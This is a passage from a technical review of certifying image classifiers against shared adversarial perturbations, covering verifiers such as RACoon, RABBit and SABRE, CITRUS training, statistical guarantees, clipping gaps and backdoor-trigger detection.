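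### Keeping the attacker inside a case

Each case covers only part of the ball, but the formula for $G$ minimises over the whole ball. In the second row of the table, the exact margins are

$$m_1 = 0.2 + \delta_1, \qquad m_2 = 0.15 - \delta_1 - \tfrac12 \delta_2 .$$

Their average is $0.175 - \tfrac14\delta_2$. Its minimum over the whole ball is $-0.075$, at $\delta_2 = 1$. These formulas do not apply at that point, because the unit would be on in both executions.

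The per-input verifier α,β-CROWN handles such constraints with one extra multiplier $\beta \ge 0$ per split. In a case with $z \le 0$, it adds $\beta z$ to the linear lower bound. This term is never positive inside the case, so the bound remains valid there. Outside the case, it raises the bound at perturbations the attacker may not use. Here $z = \delta_2$ in the first execution, and adding $\tfrac12\delta_2$ to the first bound makes the average $0.175$ everywhere. In a case with $z \ge 0$, the verifier subtracts $\beta z$ instead.

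The same multipliers rule out the impossible combination in the last row. That case requires $\delta_2 \ge 0$ and $\delta_2 + 0.1 \le 0$, so the verifier may subtract $\beta\delta_2$ from the first bound and add $\beta(\delta_2 + 0.1)$ to the second. The average of the two bounds rises by $0.05\beta$, and $\beta$ can be as large as we like. A per-input verifier would not detect this contradiction because it never combines the two executions.

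### Strong bounding

RABBit, the verifier of Suresh and colleagues, combines these splits with RACoon's joint tuning in two ways. The first, which they call strong bounding, takes a set $S$ of inputs and treats their executions as one network made of $|S|$ copies. At each step it scores the undecided ReLUs in all the copies and splits those with the highest scores. The scores come from an existing rule, BaBSR, which uses quantities the verifier has already computed to estimate how much a split would improve the bound. In the original small example, the upper line lowers the constant in the bound for $x_2$ by $\tfrac14$, and a split would remove that loss.

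For each case, RABBit then maximises

$$\sum_{i \in S} \lambda_i\, b_i(\alpha_i, \beta_i) \ -\ \varepsilon\, \Bigl\| \sum_{i \in S} \lambda_i\, a_i(\alpha_i, \beta_i) \Bigr\|_1$$

over the slopes $\alpha$, the split multipliers $\beta$ and the input weights $\lambda$, using 20 gradient steps. This is RACoon's function $G$ with the split multipliers included. If the result is non-negative in every case, the inputs in $S$ have no common perturbation. As with RACoon, the search need not reach the maximum for the proof to hold.

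Each case has its own weights $\lambda$, so the proof can rely on different inputs in different parts of the ball, which a single set of weights for the whole ball would not allow.

Suresh and colleagues measured the effect on $t^*$ for four small convolutional networks, two for CIFAR-10 and two for MNIST, using 30 randomly selected executions for each. Compared with RACoon, strong bounding improved $t^*$ by an average of 108.7% and 77.9% on the CIFAR-10 networks and 57.7% and 40.8% on the MNIST networks. The improvements over α,β-CROWN were similar, between 37.1% and 102.5%. If these percentages are relative to the size of the starting value, a 100% improvement raises a negative $t^*$ to zero.

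The weakness of strong bounding is that its cases multiply across executions. If a verifier has time for $m$ cases and spreads the splits evenly over $n$ executions, each execution is divided into only $m^{1/n}$ parts. With 4,096 cases and four executions, each execution is divided into eight parts, whereas splitting each one separately would allow 1,024.

Strong bounding also determines only whether a given set of inputs can all fail together. RACoon can do more with its improved bounds because it passes them to the mixed-integer programme that counts correct answers. But splitting gives each case different bounds, and a programme containing all of them would be too large to solve.

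### Strong branching

The second method, strong branching, splits each execution alone but returns a single linear bound for the whole ball. It holds the coefficients $a$ of an existing bound fixed and looks for the highest constant $b^*$ that it can prove:

$$m_i(\delta) \ \ge\ a \cdot \delta + b^* \qquad \text{for all } \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon .$$

Suppose the verifier has the bound $a_c \cdot \delta + b_c$ in case $c$. This bound minus $a \cdot \delta$ is at least $b_c - \varepsilon \|a_c - a\|_1$ throughout the ball, so the minimum of these values over all cases is a valid $b^*$. The mixed-integer programme receives only this one improved constant, so it does not grow with the number of cases the verifier explores.

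The two units $\mathrm{ReLU}(\delta_1 + \delta_2)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(\delta_1 - \delta_2)$ show what this can achieve. At radius 1, the backward procedure bounds their sum by $\delta_1 + 2$. If an input has the margin

$$m(\delta) = 1.5 - \mathrm{ReLU}(\delta_1 + \delta_2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(\delta_1 - \delta_2),$$

its lower bound is therefore $-0.5 - \delta_1$. Now keep the coefficient of $\delta_1$ at $-1$ and split on both units. The quantity to bound is $m(\delta) + \delta_1$:

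| Units that are on | $m(\delta) + \delta_1$ | Lowest value in the ball |
|---|---|---|
| both | $1.5 - \delta_1$ | $0.5$ |
| first only | $1.5 - \delta_2$ | $0.5$ |
| second only | $1.5 + \delta_2$ | $0.5$ |
| neither | $1.5 + \delta_1$ | $0.5$ |

The constant rises from $-0.5$ to $0.5$. The input still has an adversarial perturbation, $\delta = (1, 0)$, where its margin is $-0.5$. But if a second input has the bound $0.2 + \delta_1$, the linear programme's value for the pair rises from $-0.15$ to $0.35$, and a positive value rules out a common perturbation.

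Strong branching gains nothing on the network with score $p + \tfrac12\mathrm{ReLU}(q)$. With slope $\tfrac12$, the bound for $x_1$ already equals the true margin at $\delta_2 = 0$, and the bound for $x_2$ equals it at $\delta_2 = 1$ and $\delta_2 = -1$, so raising either constant would make the bound false. A straight line cannot match the bend in the margin, whatever its constant, so $t^*$ stays at $0.075$, while strong bounding reaches $0.2$.

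The fixed coefficients matter a great deal, and RABBit takes them from RACoon. For each selected image, it keeps the coefficients from the groups with the highest $t^*$. These are already adapted to a shared perturbation, even though RABBit then does the splitting for one execution at a time.

### Putting the two together

RABBit first runs RACoon on the batch and sets aside every image that it can prove safe individually. It then applies strong branching to the remaining images with the best per-input bounds, up to 10 for CIFAR-10 and 24 for MNIST. This proves some of these images safe individually and gives better constants for the others. RABBit spends the rest of its time on strong bounding, which processes groups of the remaining images in order of the $t^*$ that RACoon found for them.

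In the final mixed-integer programme, the new constants replace the old ones, and each group $S$ that strong bounding certifies adds the constraint that at least one of its members is correct. RABBit solves the programme again whenever it has certified another group, and keeps the highest accuracy proved so far.

RABBit is sound but incomplete. Ten images have 1,023 non-empty subsets and 24 images have about 16.8 million, so it usually runs out of time before trying them all. It also never forms groups from images outside the selected 10 or 24, even if their attacks conflict strongly.

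### The tests on batches of 50

The main comparison in the conference paper covers nine combinations of network and radius. For each, Suresh and colleagues drew ten batches of 50 images that the network classified correctly without a perturbation. Every verifier had 50 minutes per batch. The table gives the average worst-case accuracy proved, in per cent.

| Dataset and training | Radius | Per input, tuned slopes | Zeng and colleagues | RACoon | Per input, with splitting (α,β-CROWN) | RABBit |
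|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 0.07 | 59.4 | 60.0 | 60.6 | 83.6 | 84.8 |
| MNIST, DiffAI | 0.13 | 57.0 | 57.2 | 58.4 | 76.6 | 80.0 |
| MNIST, SABR | 0.15 | 38.0 | 42.2 | 45.8 | 50.4 | 63.4 |
| MNIST, CITRUS | 0.15 | 41.6 | 41.6 | 44.6 | 73.0 | 74.6 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 1/255 | 45.4 | 45.4 | 45.4 | 62.2 | 65.4 |
| CIFAR-10, DiffAI | 5/255 | 49.6 | 50.4 | 51.6 | 53.8 | 59.8 |
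| CIFAR-10, SABR | 2/255 | 75.8 | 76.8 | 78.2 | 79.4 | 84.0 |
| CIFAR-10, CITRUS | 2/255 | 76.0 | 77.0 | 78.8 | 79.2 | 83.6 |
| CIFAR-10, DiffAI (ConvBig) | 2/255 | 51.8 | 53.2 | 54.8 | 61.2 | 63.0 |

All the networks except ConvBig are the small ConvSmall type. SABR and DiffAI are training methods intended to make networks provably robust, and CITRUS is Xu and Singh's method, which targets shared perturbations.

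α,β-CROWN proved more than RACoon in all nine tests, although it treats every image as if the attacker could choose a separate perturbation for it. So on these networks, relaxation error cost more than ignoring the shared perturbation did. The MNIST network with ordinary training is an extreme case. Sharing and joint tuning together raised the proved accuracy from 59.4% to 60.6%, whereas splitting each execution alone raised it to 83.6%. Using the shared perturbation as well then added only 1.2 points.

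On the small CIFAR-10 network trained with DiffAI, however, splitting alone added 4.2 points to the 49.6% from tuned slopes, and RABBit added another 6.0. Without splitting, RACoon gained only 2.0 points from the shared perturbation. Loose bounds can hide a conflict between two attacks, and splitting may reveal it. In six of the nine tests, RABBit's lead over α,β-CROWN was larger than RACoon's lead over per-input verification with tuned slopes.

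Not all of RABBit's lead over α,β-CROWN comes from using the shared perturbation, because α,β-CROWN may have left some images undecided when time ran out. MNBaB, which relaxes several units together, and GCP-CROWN, which adds extra linear constraints called cutting planes, also verify each input separately, and they sometimes proved more than α,β-CROWN. On the MNIST network trained with SABR, GCP-CROWN reached 60.2%, so better per-input verification could have closed about 10 of the 13 points between α,β-CROWN and RABBit. RABBit led the best per-input verifier in each test by 0.6 to 4.8 points, where one image in a batch of 50 counts for two points.

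A time limit can also favour one method over another, so Suresh and colleagues plotted proved accuracy against time for three small CIFAR-10 networks. To make the comparison fair, they first removed, for both verifiers, the images that tuned slopes alone could prove safe. RABBit was ahead of α,β-CROWN throughout.

Strong bounding and strong branching, used separately, never differed by more than 0.8 points, and combining them added between 0.2 and 1.6 points to the better score. This similarity is a little surprising because the two methods use computing time so differently. But both can also prove single images safe, which probably accounts for much of what each achieves.

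RaVeN is too slow to run on batches of 50 images, so the comparison with it uses batches of five. On the MNIST network trained with DiffAI, RaVeN proved 66%, RACoon 63% and RABBit 82%. Across the five networks compared, RABBit proved 3 to 16 percentage points more than RaVeN. Splitting also helped with a weaker requirement, that the correct class be among the two highest-scoring ones. RABBit proved this for 78% of images on a CIFAR-10 network, compared with 75% for α,β-CROWN, and for 91% on an MNIST network, compared with 89%.

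### Why RACoon's lead is smaller here

In the table above, RACoon proves at most 3.6 points more than the method of Zeng and colleagues. In Banerjee and Singh's tests, it proved up to 22 points more. Most of the difference between the two results seems to come from the choice of networks and batch size.

The largest leads in the original tests were on networks trained with IBP and COLT, neither of which appears in the nine tests above. For the two kinds of training that appear in both papers, the results agree fairly well when the batches are of similar size. Banerjee and Singh found that when the batch grew from 20 images to 50, RACoon's lead fell from 6 points to 1 on the ordinarily trained MNIST network, and from 7 points to 2.4 on the MNIST network trained with DiffAI. The corresponding leads in the RABBit tests, at the same or a slightly smaller radius, are 0.6 and 1.2 points.

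Larger batches reduce the lead because RACoon tunes slopes jointly for only a few images. With its usual setting of six images, joint tuning can add at most six correct answers, which is 30 percentage points on a batch of 20 but only 12 on a batch of 50. However, on the network trained with COLT, the lead was 15.8 points with 50 images. That is more than six images could produce, so that run probably used a different setting.

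The method of Zeng and colleagues may also have had better bounds in the newer RABBit tests. Banerjee and Singh had given it fixed slopes, and part of RACoon's lead came from tuning the slopes for each image separately. In the RABBit tests, the method never scored below per-input verification with tuned slopes, and the two scored the same on two networks. This suggests that it started from tuned slopes, although Suresh and colleagues do not say which slopes they used.

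### Splitting on the difference between two executions

RABBit splits on whether a unit is on or off in one execution. SABRE, a verifier Fukuda and colleagues published in August 2026, instead splits on which of two executions feeds the larger number into the unit. It builds on RaVeN's bounds for the difference $d = z_a - z_b$ between these numbers and the difference $w$ between the unit's outputs. If the sign of $d$ is unknown, RaVeN has to enclose $w$ between two slanted lines. SABRE considers $d \ge 0$ and $d \le 0$ separately. In each case, $w$ lies between 0 and $d$, which is a much smaller region.

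In a small worked example, splitting on a single unit narrows the difference between two outputs to the interval $[-0.15,\, 0.15]$, while splitting on a difference narrows it to $[-0.067,\, 0.15]$. But knowing the sign of a difference $d$ does not make a unit linear, so SABRE remains incomplete even if it splits on every difference in the network.

SABRE is designed to verify global robustness, which requires that any two sufficiently close inputs from a given region produce nearly the same output. Fukuda and colleagues tested it on 817 global robustness problems, with time limits from 7 minutes to 2 hours. They ran RaVeN first and then counted how many more problems each kind of splitting solved. RABBit cannot handle global robustness directly, so they adapted its strategy of splitting on single units.

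| Benchmark | Problems | Solved by RaVeN | Added by splitting on single units | Added by SABRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (aircraft collision avoidance) | 230 | 42 | 12 | 67 |
| MNIST, fully connected network | 156 | 31 | 23 | 54 |
| MNIST, convolutional network | 156 | 23 | 6 | 27 |
| CIFAR-10 | 158 | 10 | 28 | 23 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 117 | 9 | 24 | 33 |

SABRE solved 204 additional problems in total, and splitting on single units solved 93. Randomly choosing which difference to split on reduced SABRE's gain from 67 to 44 problems on ACAS Xu and from 23 to 8 on CIFAR-10.

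CIFAR-10 was the exception. When the two inputs could differ by at most 1/256 per pixel, SABRE added 5 problems and splitting on single units added 16. At 3/256, SABRE added 8 and single-unit splitting added 4. Fukuda and colleagues explain that small input differences lead to narrow ranges for $d$, so a split removes little error. The CIFAR-10 network also has many undecided ReLUs, and each split on a difference improves only a small part of it.

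These results may not carry over to common perturbations, for which $d$ is already known exactly throughout the first hidden layer. Splitting on $d$ could therefore help only in deeper layers, where its sign may be uncertain. Fukuda and colleagues propose a verifier that chooses between the two kinds of split at each step, but they have not yet worked out how it should choose.

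## How far do the results carry to other inputs, other networks and real attacks?

A certificate from any of these verifiers covers the inputs in one batch, one set of network weights, and an attacker who adds the same $\delta$ to every input. Users mostly care about future inputs, and real attackers rarely limit themselves to plain addition. A statistical theorem extends the certificate to new inputs, with a guarantee that is weaker by a known amount. There is no such theorem for other networks or other kinds of attack.

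### From a batch to all inputs

Let $U(\delta)$ be the share of all inputs from some distribution that the network classifies correctly after the attacker adds $\delta$. Suppose a verifier has proved a worst-case accuracy of $\hat c$ on $n$ inputs drawn independently from that distribution. Theorem 2 of Zeng and colleagues states that, with probability at least $1 - \xi$,

$$U(\delta) \ \ge\ \hat c - \rho(\xi, n) \qquad \text{for all } \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon ,$$

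where the penalty $\rho$ is the positive solution of

$$(1 + 4\rho)\ln(1 + 4\rho) - 4\rho \ =\ \frac{4}{n} \ln\frac{1}{\xi} .$$

The number $\xi$ is the accepted risk of drawing a batch that gives a false guarantee. With $\xi = 0.1$, at most one batch in ten does so.

The guarantee covers infinitely many perturbations, so one might expect the penalty to grow with the number of pixels. It doesn't, because the proof needs the batch to be representative at only one point. Let $\delta_0$ be the perturbation in the ball with the lowest $U$. It depends on the network and the distribution but not on the batch. Under this one perturbation, counting the correct answers in the batch is like counting heads in $n$ tosses of a biased coin. Bennett's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average of independent draws strays from its expected value, then shows that the share of correct answers exceeds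 $U(\delta_0)$ by more than $\rho$ with probability at most $\xi$. The certified value $\hat c$ holds for every $\delta$ in the ball, including $\delta_0$, so outside these unlucky cases

$$\hat c \ \le\ \text{share of the batch correct under } \delta_0 \ \le\ U(\delta_0) + \rho \ \le\ U(\delta) + \rho .$$

Nobody has to know what $\delta_0$ is.

Zeng and colleagues apply Bennett's inequality to the inputs that the linear bounds certify under $\delta_0$. This works for their mixed-integer programme, which bounds each input separately. RACoon tunes the bounds of several inputs together, so whether it certifies one image can depend on the others in the batch, and the draws are no longer independent. Counting the inputs that the network gets right instead, as above, avoids this problem and makes the theorem valid for any sound verifier.

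The table below gives the penalties at 90% confidence. Its last two columns give the guarantee for all inputs in the best case, when the verifier certifies every image in the batch.

| Images in the batch | Penalty (percentage points) | Guarantee from Theorem 2 | Guarantee from an exact calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 27.6 | 72.4% | 89.1% |
| 100 | 11.5 | 88.5% | 97.7% |
| 1,000 | 3.5 | 96.5% | 99.8% |

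If $U(\delta_0)$ were below 89.1%, the chance of 20 correct answers out of 20 would be below $0.891^{20}$, or about 10%. Theorem 2 is looser than this exact calculation because Bennett's inequality contains the variance of a single draw, and the proof replaces it with the largest possible value, $\tfrac14$, which is far too high when almost every answer is correct. Hoeffding's simpler inequality, which needs no knowledge of the variance, gives a smaller penalty of 24.0 points for 20 images and 10.7 for 100.

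Zeng and colleagues applied the theorem to 1,000 MNIST images and the ordinarily trained Conv-4-layer network at radius 6/255. They concluded with at least 90% probability that the network's accuracy under any shared perturbation is above 84.73%. Adding back the theorem's 3.5-point penalty shows that the programme certified 882 of the 1,000 images. From that count, the exact method would give a lower bound of about 86.8%. At 99% confidence, the theorem's penalty would rise to 5.0 points.

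With small batches, the penalty can be large relative to the certified share. For the ordinarily trained MNIST network at radius 0.08, RACoon proved 54.0% on average over ten batches of 20, from which Banerjee and Singh derive a guarantee of only 26.5% for the whole distribution. If the ten batches are independent draws, the same runs support a guarantee of 46.0%. In each batch, the certified share is at most the share that the network gets right under $\delta_0$, so the average of the ten certified shares is at most the share of all 200 images that it gets right under $\delta_0$. The penalty is therefore the one for 200 images, which is 8.0 points. Solving many small mixed-integer programmes is also much easier than solving one large one, although it loses some of the benefit of sharing $\delta$.

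The theorem does not cover inputs from a different distribution, such as digits from another scanner or photographs taken in fog. It also fails if the batch was used to train the network, because the images are then not a fair sample of new ones.

*Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification*, by Blohm, Indri and colleagues, gives a related result for attackers who can tailor the perturbation to each input. It draws a sample of inputs, checks the robustness of each with an existing method, and derives a probabilistic guarantee that extends beyond the sample. The required sample size does not depend on the number of input dimensions or classes either.

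### How much depends on training

A certificate does not transfer to another network, even one with the same architecture, because the verifier computes every bound from the weights. The verifier must therefore run again after any retraining or fine-tuning. The experiments show which kinds of training tend to produce networks that a verifier can certify.

Zeng and colleagues compared six ways of training the residual network ResNet-4B on what they describe as CIFAR-10. FGSM training uses images attacked with one gradient step, and PGD training uses images attacked with several. Universal adversarial training (UAT), which has FGSM and PGD versions, uses a shared perturbation instead. IBP training minimises a loss computed from interval bounds. The table gives percentages at two radii. "Attacked" is the lowest accuracy under the three universal attacks that Zeng and colleagues also used to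 check their certificates.

| Training | Clean, 16/255 | Attacked, 16/255 | Certified, 16/255 | Attacked, 80/255 | Certified, 80/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.03 | 98.62 | 0.33 | 26.46 | 0 |
| FGSM | 98.97 | 98.87 | 27.33 | 79.22 | 0 |
| PGD | 98.88 | 98.82 | 30.67 | 95.13 | 0 |
| UAT, FGSM | 98.99 | 98.82 | 24.00 | 96.68 | 0 |
| UAT, PGD | 98.99 | 98.89 | 28.99 | 97.50 | 0 |
| IBP | 98.64 | 98.59 | 95.66 | 94.83 | 40.67 |

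At radius 16/255, the attacks hardly affect any of the networks, but the certified share ranges from almost nothing to 95.66%. At 80/255, the UAT network with PGD stays at 97.50% or more under the attacks, but the verifier certifies none of its images. So most of the variation in the certified columns reflects how tight the bounds are. IBP training is designed to make them tight, since it lowers the loss by narrowing the range of every unit.

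These figures need some caution because they do not look like CIFAR-10 results. A clean accuracy of 98.64% after IBP training would be extraordinary on that dataset. For radius 8/255, Xu and Singh report clean CIFAR-10 accuracies of 48.94% with IBP training and 87.25% with PGD training.

The choice of test images does not seem to explain it. Zeng and colleagues don't say whether they dropped misclassified images from their samples of 100. But 99.03% cannot be a share of 100 images, or an average of three such shares, so the clean accuracies must come from a larger set. If that set was the training data, that could explain the ordinary network's high clean accuracy, since the CIFAR-10 networks were trained for 500 epochs. It would not explain why a perturbation of 16/255 lowers that network's accuracy by only 0.41 points, when they found ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 networks very vulnerable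 even at 1/255.

The table is also hard to reconcile with their main results, in which ResNet-4B, trained on attacks of radius 8/255, had a certified share of zero at radius 3/255. The figures for 16/255 would be ordinary for MNIST, where Xu and Singh report 98.84% clean and 98.12% certified accuracy for IBP training at radius 0.1, or about 25/255. A mislabelled dataset would therefore explain much of the discrepancy, but neither the paper nor the README of Zeng and colleagues' published code confirms this or rules it out.

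The ranking of the training methods is better supported than the exact percentages. In Banerjee and Singh's tests on CIFAR-10, RACoon proved 29% at radius 3/255 for a ConvSmall network trained on PGD attacks. For the same architecture trained with DiffAI, it proved 30% at 8/255, more than two and a half times the radius.

### Training against shared perturbations

With CITRUS, Xu and Singh choose the network's weights $\theta$ to minimise

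$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \ \mathbb E_{(x, y)} \bigl[ L(f_\theta(x + \delta), y) \bigr] ,$$

where $L$ is the training loss and the average runs over the data. In standard robust training the maximum is inside the average, so every input gets its own worst $\delta$.

The shared maximum is too hard to compute, so Xu and Singh bound it from above using k-common perturbations, which fool at least $k$ inputs. If the worst shared $\delta$ is one of these, the loss it causes on each input is at most the highest loss that any k-common perturbation causes on that input. A larger $k$ allows fewer perturbations and gives a tighter bound. Setting $k = 1$ is close to standard certified training. CITRUS uses $k = 2$, so it considers only perturbations that fool at least two inputs.

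This choice leads to an unusual rule. For an input $x_i$, the dangerous perturbations are those that fool $x_i$ and at least one other input. They all belong to the set of perturbations that fool some other input, so CITRUS can train $x_i$ on that set and ignore the attacks on $x_i$ itself. For each training batch, it proceeds as follows:

1. For every input $x_j$, a 20-step PGD attack looks for an adversarial perturbation $v_j$ of size at most $\varepsilon - \tau$, where $\tau$ is a small radius.
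2. For every pair $i \ne j$, interval arithmetic bounds the class scores on the box of radius $\tau$ around $x_i + v_j$.
3. The loss for $x_i$ adds up the results over all the other inputs:

$$\sum_{j \ne i} \ln \Bigl( 1 + \sum_{c \ne y_i} e^{\,\overline o_c - \underline o_{y_i}} \Bigr) .$$

Here $\overline o_c$ is the upper bound on the score of a wrong class $c$ in the box, and $\underline o_{y_i}$ is the lower bound on the score of the correct class. With five images per batch, each image goes through the network in four boxes, one for each of the other images' perturbations.

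The boxes cover only part of the dangerous region, so training alone gives no guarantee. Xu and Singh therefore ran RACoon on the trained networks, five images at a time, over the whole test set. The table compares CITRUS with whichever earlier method had the highest certified accuracy in each case. TAPS combines attacks with interval bounds, and TinyImageNet is a set of small photographs in 200 classes.

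| Dataset | Radius | CITRUS, clean | CITRUS, certified | Best earlier method | Its clean accuracy | Its certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 99.27 | 98.41 | TAPS | 99.19 | 98.65 |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 99.04 | 95.61 | SABR | 98.75 | 95.37 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 83.45 | 66.98 | TAPS | 79.76 | 66.62 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 63.12 | 39.88 | SABR | 52.38 | 41.57 |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 35.62 | 26.27 | TAPS | 28.98 | 24.71 |

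The benefit is mainly in clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, CITRUS's clean accuracy is 10.7 points higher than SABR's, while its certified accuracy is 1.7 points lower. A further test supports ignoring each image's own attack. When Xu and Singh added the boxes for those attacks to the training, clean accuracy fell from 63.12% to 50.24%, and certified accuracy rose by only 0.18 points.

Training this way takes four to five times as long as SABR, and the time grows with the square of the batch size. The resulting networks are also still much less accurate on clean images than networks trained by methods that don't provide a proof of robustness. The best version of universal adversarial training in the comparison reached 94.91% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images, but RACoon could certify only 1.51% at radius 8/255.

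These certified accuracies are averages over 10,000 test images, so subtracting about 1.1 points gives a lower bound, at 90% confidence, on certified accuracy for new images from the same source. For CITRUS on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, that bound is 38.8%, provided nobody used the test images to choose the network's settings. Xu and Singh warn that the method may give a false sense of security where attacks on single inputs are feasible.

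### Networks that are too large

Zeng and colleagues call scaling to ImageNet networks an open problem, and Banerjee and Singh say that RACoon does not scale to them. The largest network in RACoon's tests has 2.5 million parameters. The CITRUS networks are bigger. The one for CIFAR-10 has about 17 million weights, judging by its layer sizes. Certifying the TinyImageNet test set took about 18 hours.

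For a standard ImageNet classifier with 1,000 classes, a batch of 20 images would need 19,980 linear bounds, one for each wrong class of each image. An image of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours has 150,528 coordinates, so the bounds alone would contain about three billion numbers. The mixed-integer programme would have 20,000 yes-or-no variables, compared with 200 for ten classes. Even if a computer could handle this, the bounds would probably be too loose after so many layers to prove much.

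More recent work has improved precision more than scale. RABBit's largest test problems use CIFAR-10, and SABRE's use CIFAR-10 and traffic signs. Other recent research on certification still considers one input at a time. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) measures the share of inputs that individually withstand every perturbation, and *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) uses the same definition of robustness. Such advances could still help, because verifiers for shared perturbations build on per-input bounds.

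This size limit does not apply to attacks. A common perturbation from Huang and colleagues worked on CLIP encoders, which are far larger than any of the certified networks.

### Clipping gives each image a different change

Cullen, Montague and colleagues argue in *Position* that users' expectations of "guaranteed" robustness can create security risks. For shared perturbations, one gap between the guarantee and the attack comes from the range of values a pixel can take.

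A pixel value must lie between 0 and 1. If $x_i + \delta$ falls outside this range, software normally clips it to the nearest valid value. Lowering every pixel by $0.3$ therefore leaves black pixels unchanged and lowers bright ones by the full amount. Because of clipping, the effective change differs from one image to the next even when the attacker adds the same $\delta$ to each.

Clipping is harmless for per-input verification because it only moves a pixel closer to its original value, so the clipped image stays inside the ball. But it can invalidate a certificate for a shared $\delta$, which assumes that the change is the same for all inputs, because clipping can alter some inputs' changes more than others.

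A classifier with two pixels is enough to show this. Let the score be $s(p, q) = p + q - 0.6$, with class A for scores of at least 0 and class B otherwise. The input $x_1 = (0.4,\, 0.3)$ has score $0.1$ and belongs to A, and $x_2 = (0,\, 0.5)$ has score $-0.1$ and belongs to B. Without clipping, the margins are

$$m_1 = 0.1 + \delta_1 + \delta_2, \qquad m_2 = 0.1 - \delta_1 - \delta_2 .$$

They always add up to $0.2$, so the linear programme gives $t^* = 0.1$ at any radius and certifies that no common perturbation exists.

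Now suppose the attacker adds $\delta = (-0.3,\, 0.15)$ and clips the result. The first input becomes $(0.1,\, 0.45)$, with score $-0.05$, and the network classifies it as B. The first pixel of $x_2$ is already 0 and clipping keeps it there, so the second input becomes $(0,\, 0.65)$, with score $0.05$, and the network classifies it as A. Both classifications are wrong, although the certificate is correct for the unclipped sum. With clipping, the pair is safe only up to radius $0.2$, compared with the radius of $0.05$ from per-input verification.

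MNIST is especially exposed because most pixels in its images are completely black and many of the rest are nearly white, so almost any perturbation changes the background and the strokes by different amounts.

Zeng and colleagues, like Banerjee and Singh, define the ball by its norm and radius and put no limits on the perturbed pixels. Neither paper discusses clipping, and the README for Zeng and colleagues' code does not mention it. The quick-start example for *auto_LiRPA* also specifies a perturbation only by its norm and radius. Certificates for the problem as the papers define it cover unclipped sums of input and perturbation. Anyone who wants to use them against an attacker who clips would need to check the code or change the calculation.

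The calculation is not hard to change. Clipping is itself a small piece of ReLU network, since

$$\text{clip}(z) = \mathrm{ReLU}(z) - \mathrm{ReLU}(z - 1)$$

returns 0 below 0, $z$ between 0 and 1, and 1 above 1. If we place this in front of the network, the verifier can bound the margins as functions of the original $\delta$, which is still the same for every image. The linear programme and the mixed-integer programme then work as before. The price is an extra relaxation for every pixel that $\delta$ could push out of range, and on MNIST that is most of them.

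Adding the constraint $0 \le x_i + \delta \le 1$ for every image in the batch would be a mistake, because it removes perturbations that the attacker can use. In the example, the first pixel of $x_2$ is 0, so the constraint forces $\delta_1 \ge 0$ and excludes the successful attack. If a pixel is black in one image and white in another, the constraint forbids any change to it.

### Stickers, patches and triggers

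Physical attacks are even less like simple addition. *Robust Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2022) develops attacks that still work when the perturbation changes in scale or intensity before it reaches the network, as it may in practice. The certificate covers a perturbation whose intensity falls by the same factor for every image, because the weakened perturbation is still a single vector in the ball. It does not cover the case where the factor depends on the lighting in each scene, because the images then no longer share a perturbation.

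The semi-transparent sticker on a camera lens is a borderline case, because the change it makes to a pixel depends on the pixel's original value. If the sticker has colour $c$ at some pixel and lets through a share $1 - a$ of the light, a pixel value $x$ becomes $(1 - a)x + ac$, a change of $a(c - x)$. With $a = 0.1$, the changes to a black and a white pixel differ by $0.1$, or about 25 steps on the scale from 0 to 255. If $a$ is known, the verifier can first multiply the images by $1 - a$ and then treat $ac$ as the shared perturbation. If $a$ is unknown, it becomes another shared variable that multiplies the image.

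An opaque patch replaces pixels instead of adding to them, so the change again depends on the image beneath. The images share the content of the patch. A verifier could therefore treat the patch pixels as shared unknowns between 0 and 1 and hold the rest of each image fixed. For a 5-by-5-pixel greyscale patch in a known position, the linear programme would have only 25 shared unknowns. Zeng and colleagues do not try this, and bounds over such a wide range of pixel values might be too loose to use.

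The l-infinity ball describes a patch poorly, because a ball large enough to contain one also allows changes of the same size at every other pixel. At radius 1, if perturbed pixels are clipped to the valid range, an attacker can choose a $\delta$ whose coordinates are all $1$ or $-1$ and turn every image into the same black-and-white picture. The network then gives the same answer for every image and can be right for only one class, so even an exact verifier could not prove a high worst-case accuracy at that radius.

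Many backdoor triggers are of this kind. Zeng and colleagues tested BadNets, a backdoor attack whose trigger changes some pixels by the full 255/255. The poisoned network's certified accuracy did not differ from a clean network's, so the certificate did not reveal the backdoor, although it had done so for the faint trigger.

For large triggers, they use the certified share as a detector instead. They train ten networks on the suspect data with PGD attacks of radius 16/255, feed them 100 images of random noise, and compute the certified share for each class. With poisoned CIFAR-10 data, only the attacker's target class had a high share, and this share rose with the proportion of poisoned images. They attribute this to the training, which discourages the network from relying on fragile features and so makes the trigger stand out as an easy feature to learn. The method also found the target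 class for two other backdoor attacks. Unlike a certificate, it cannot prove that a dataset has no backdoor.
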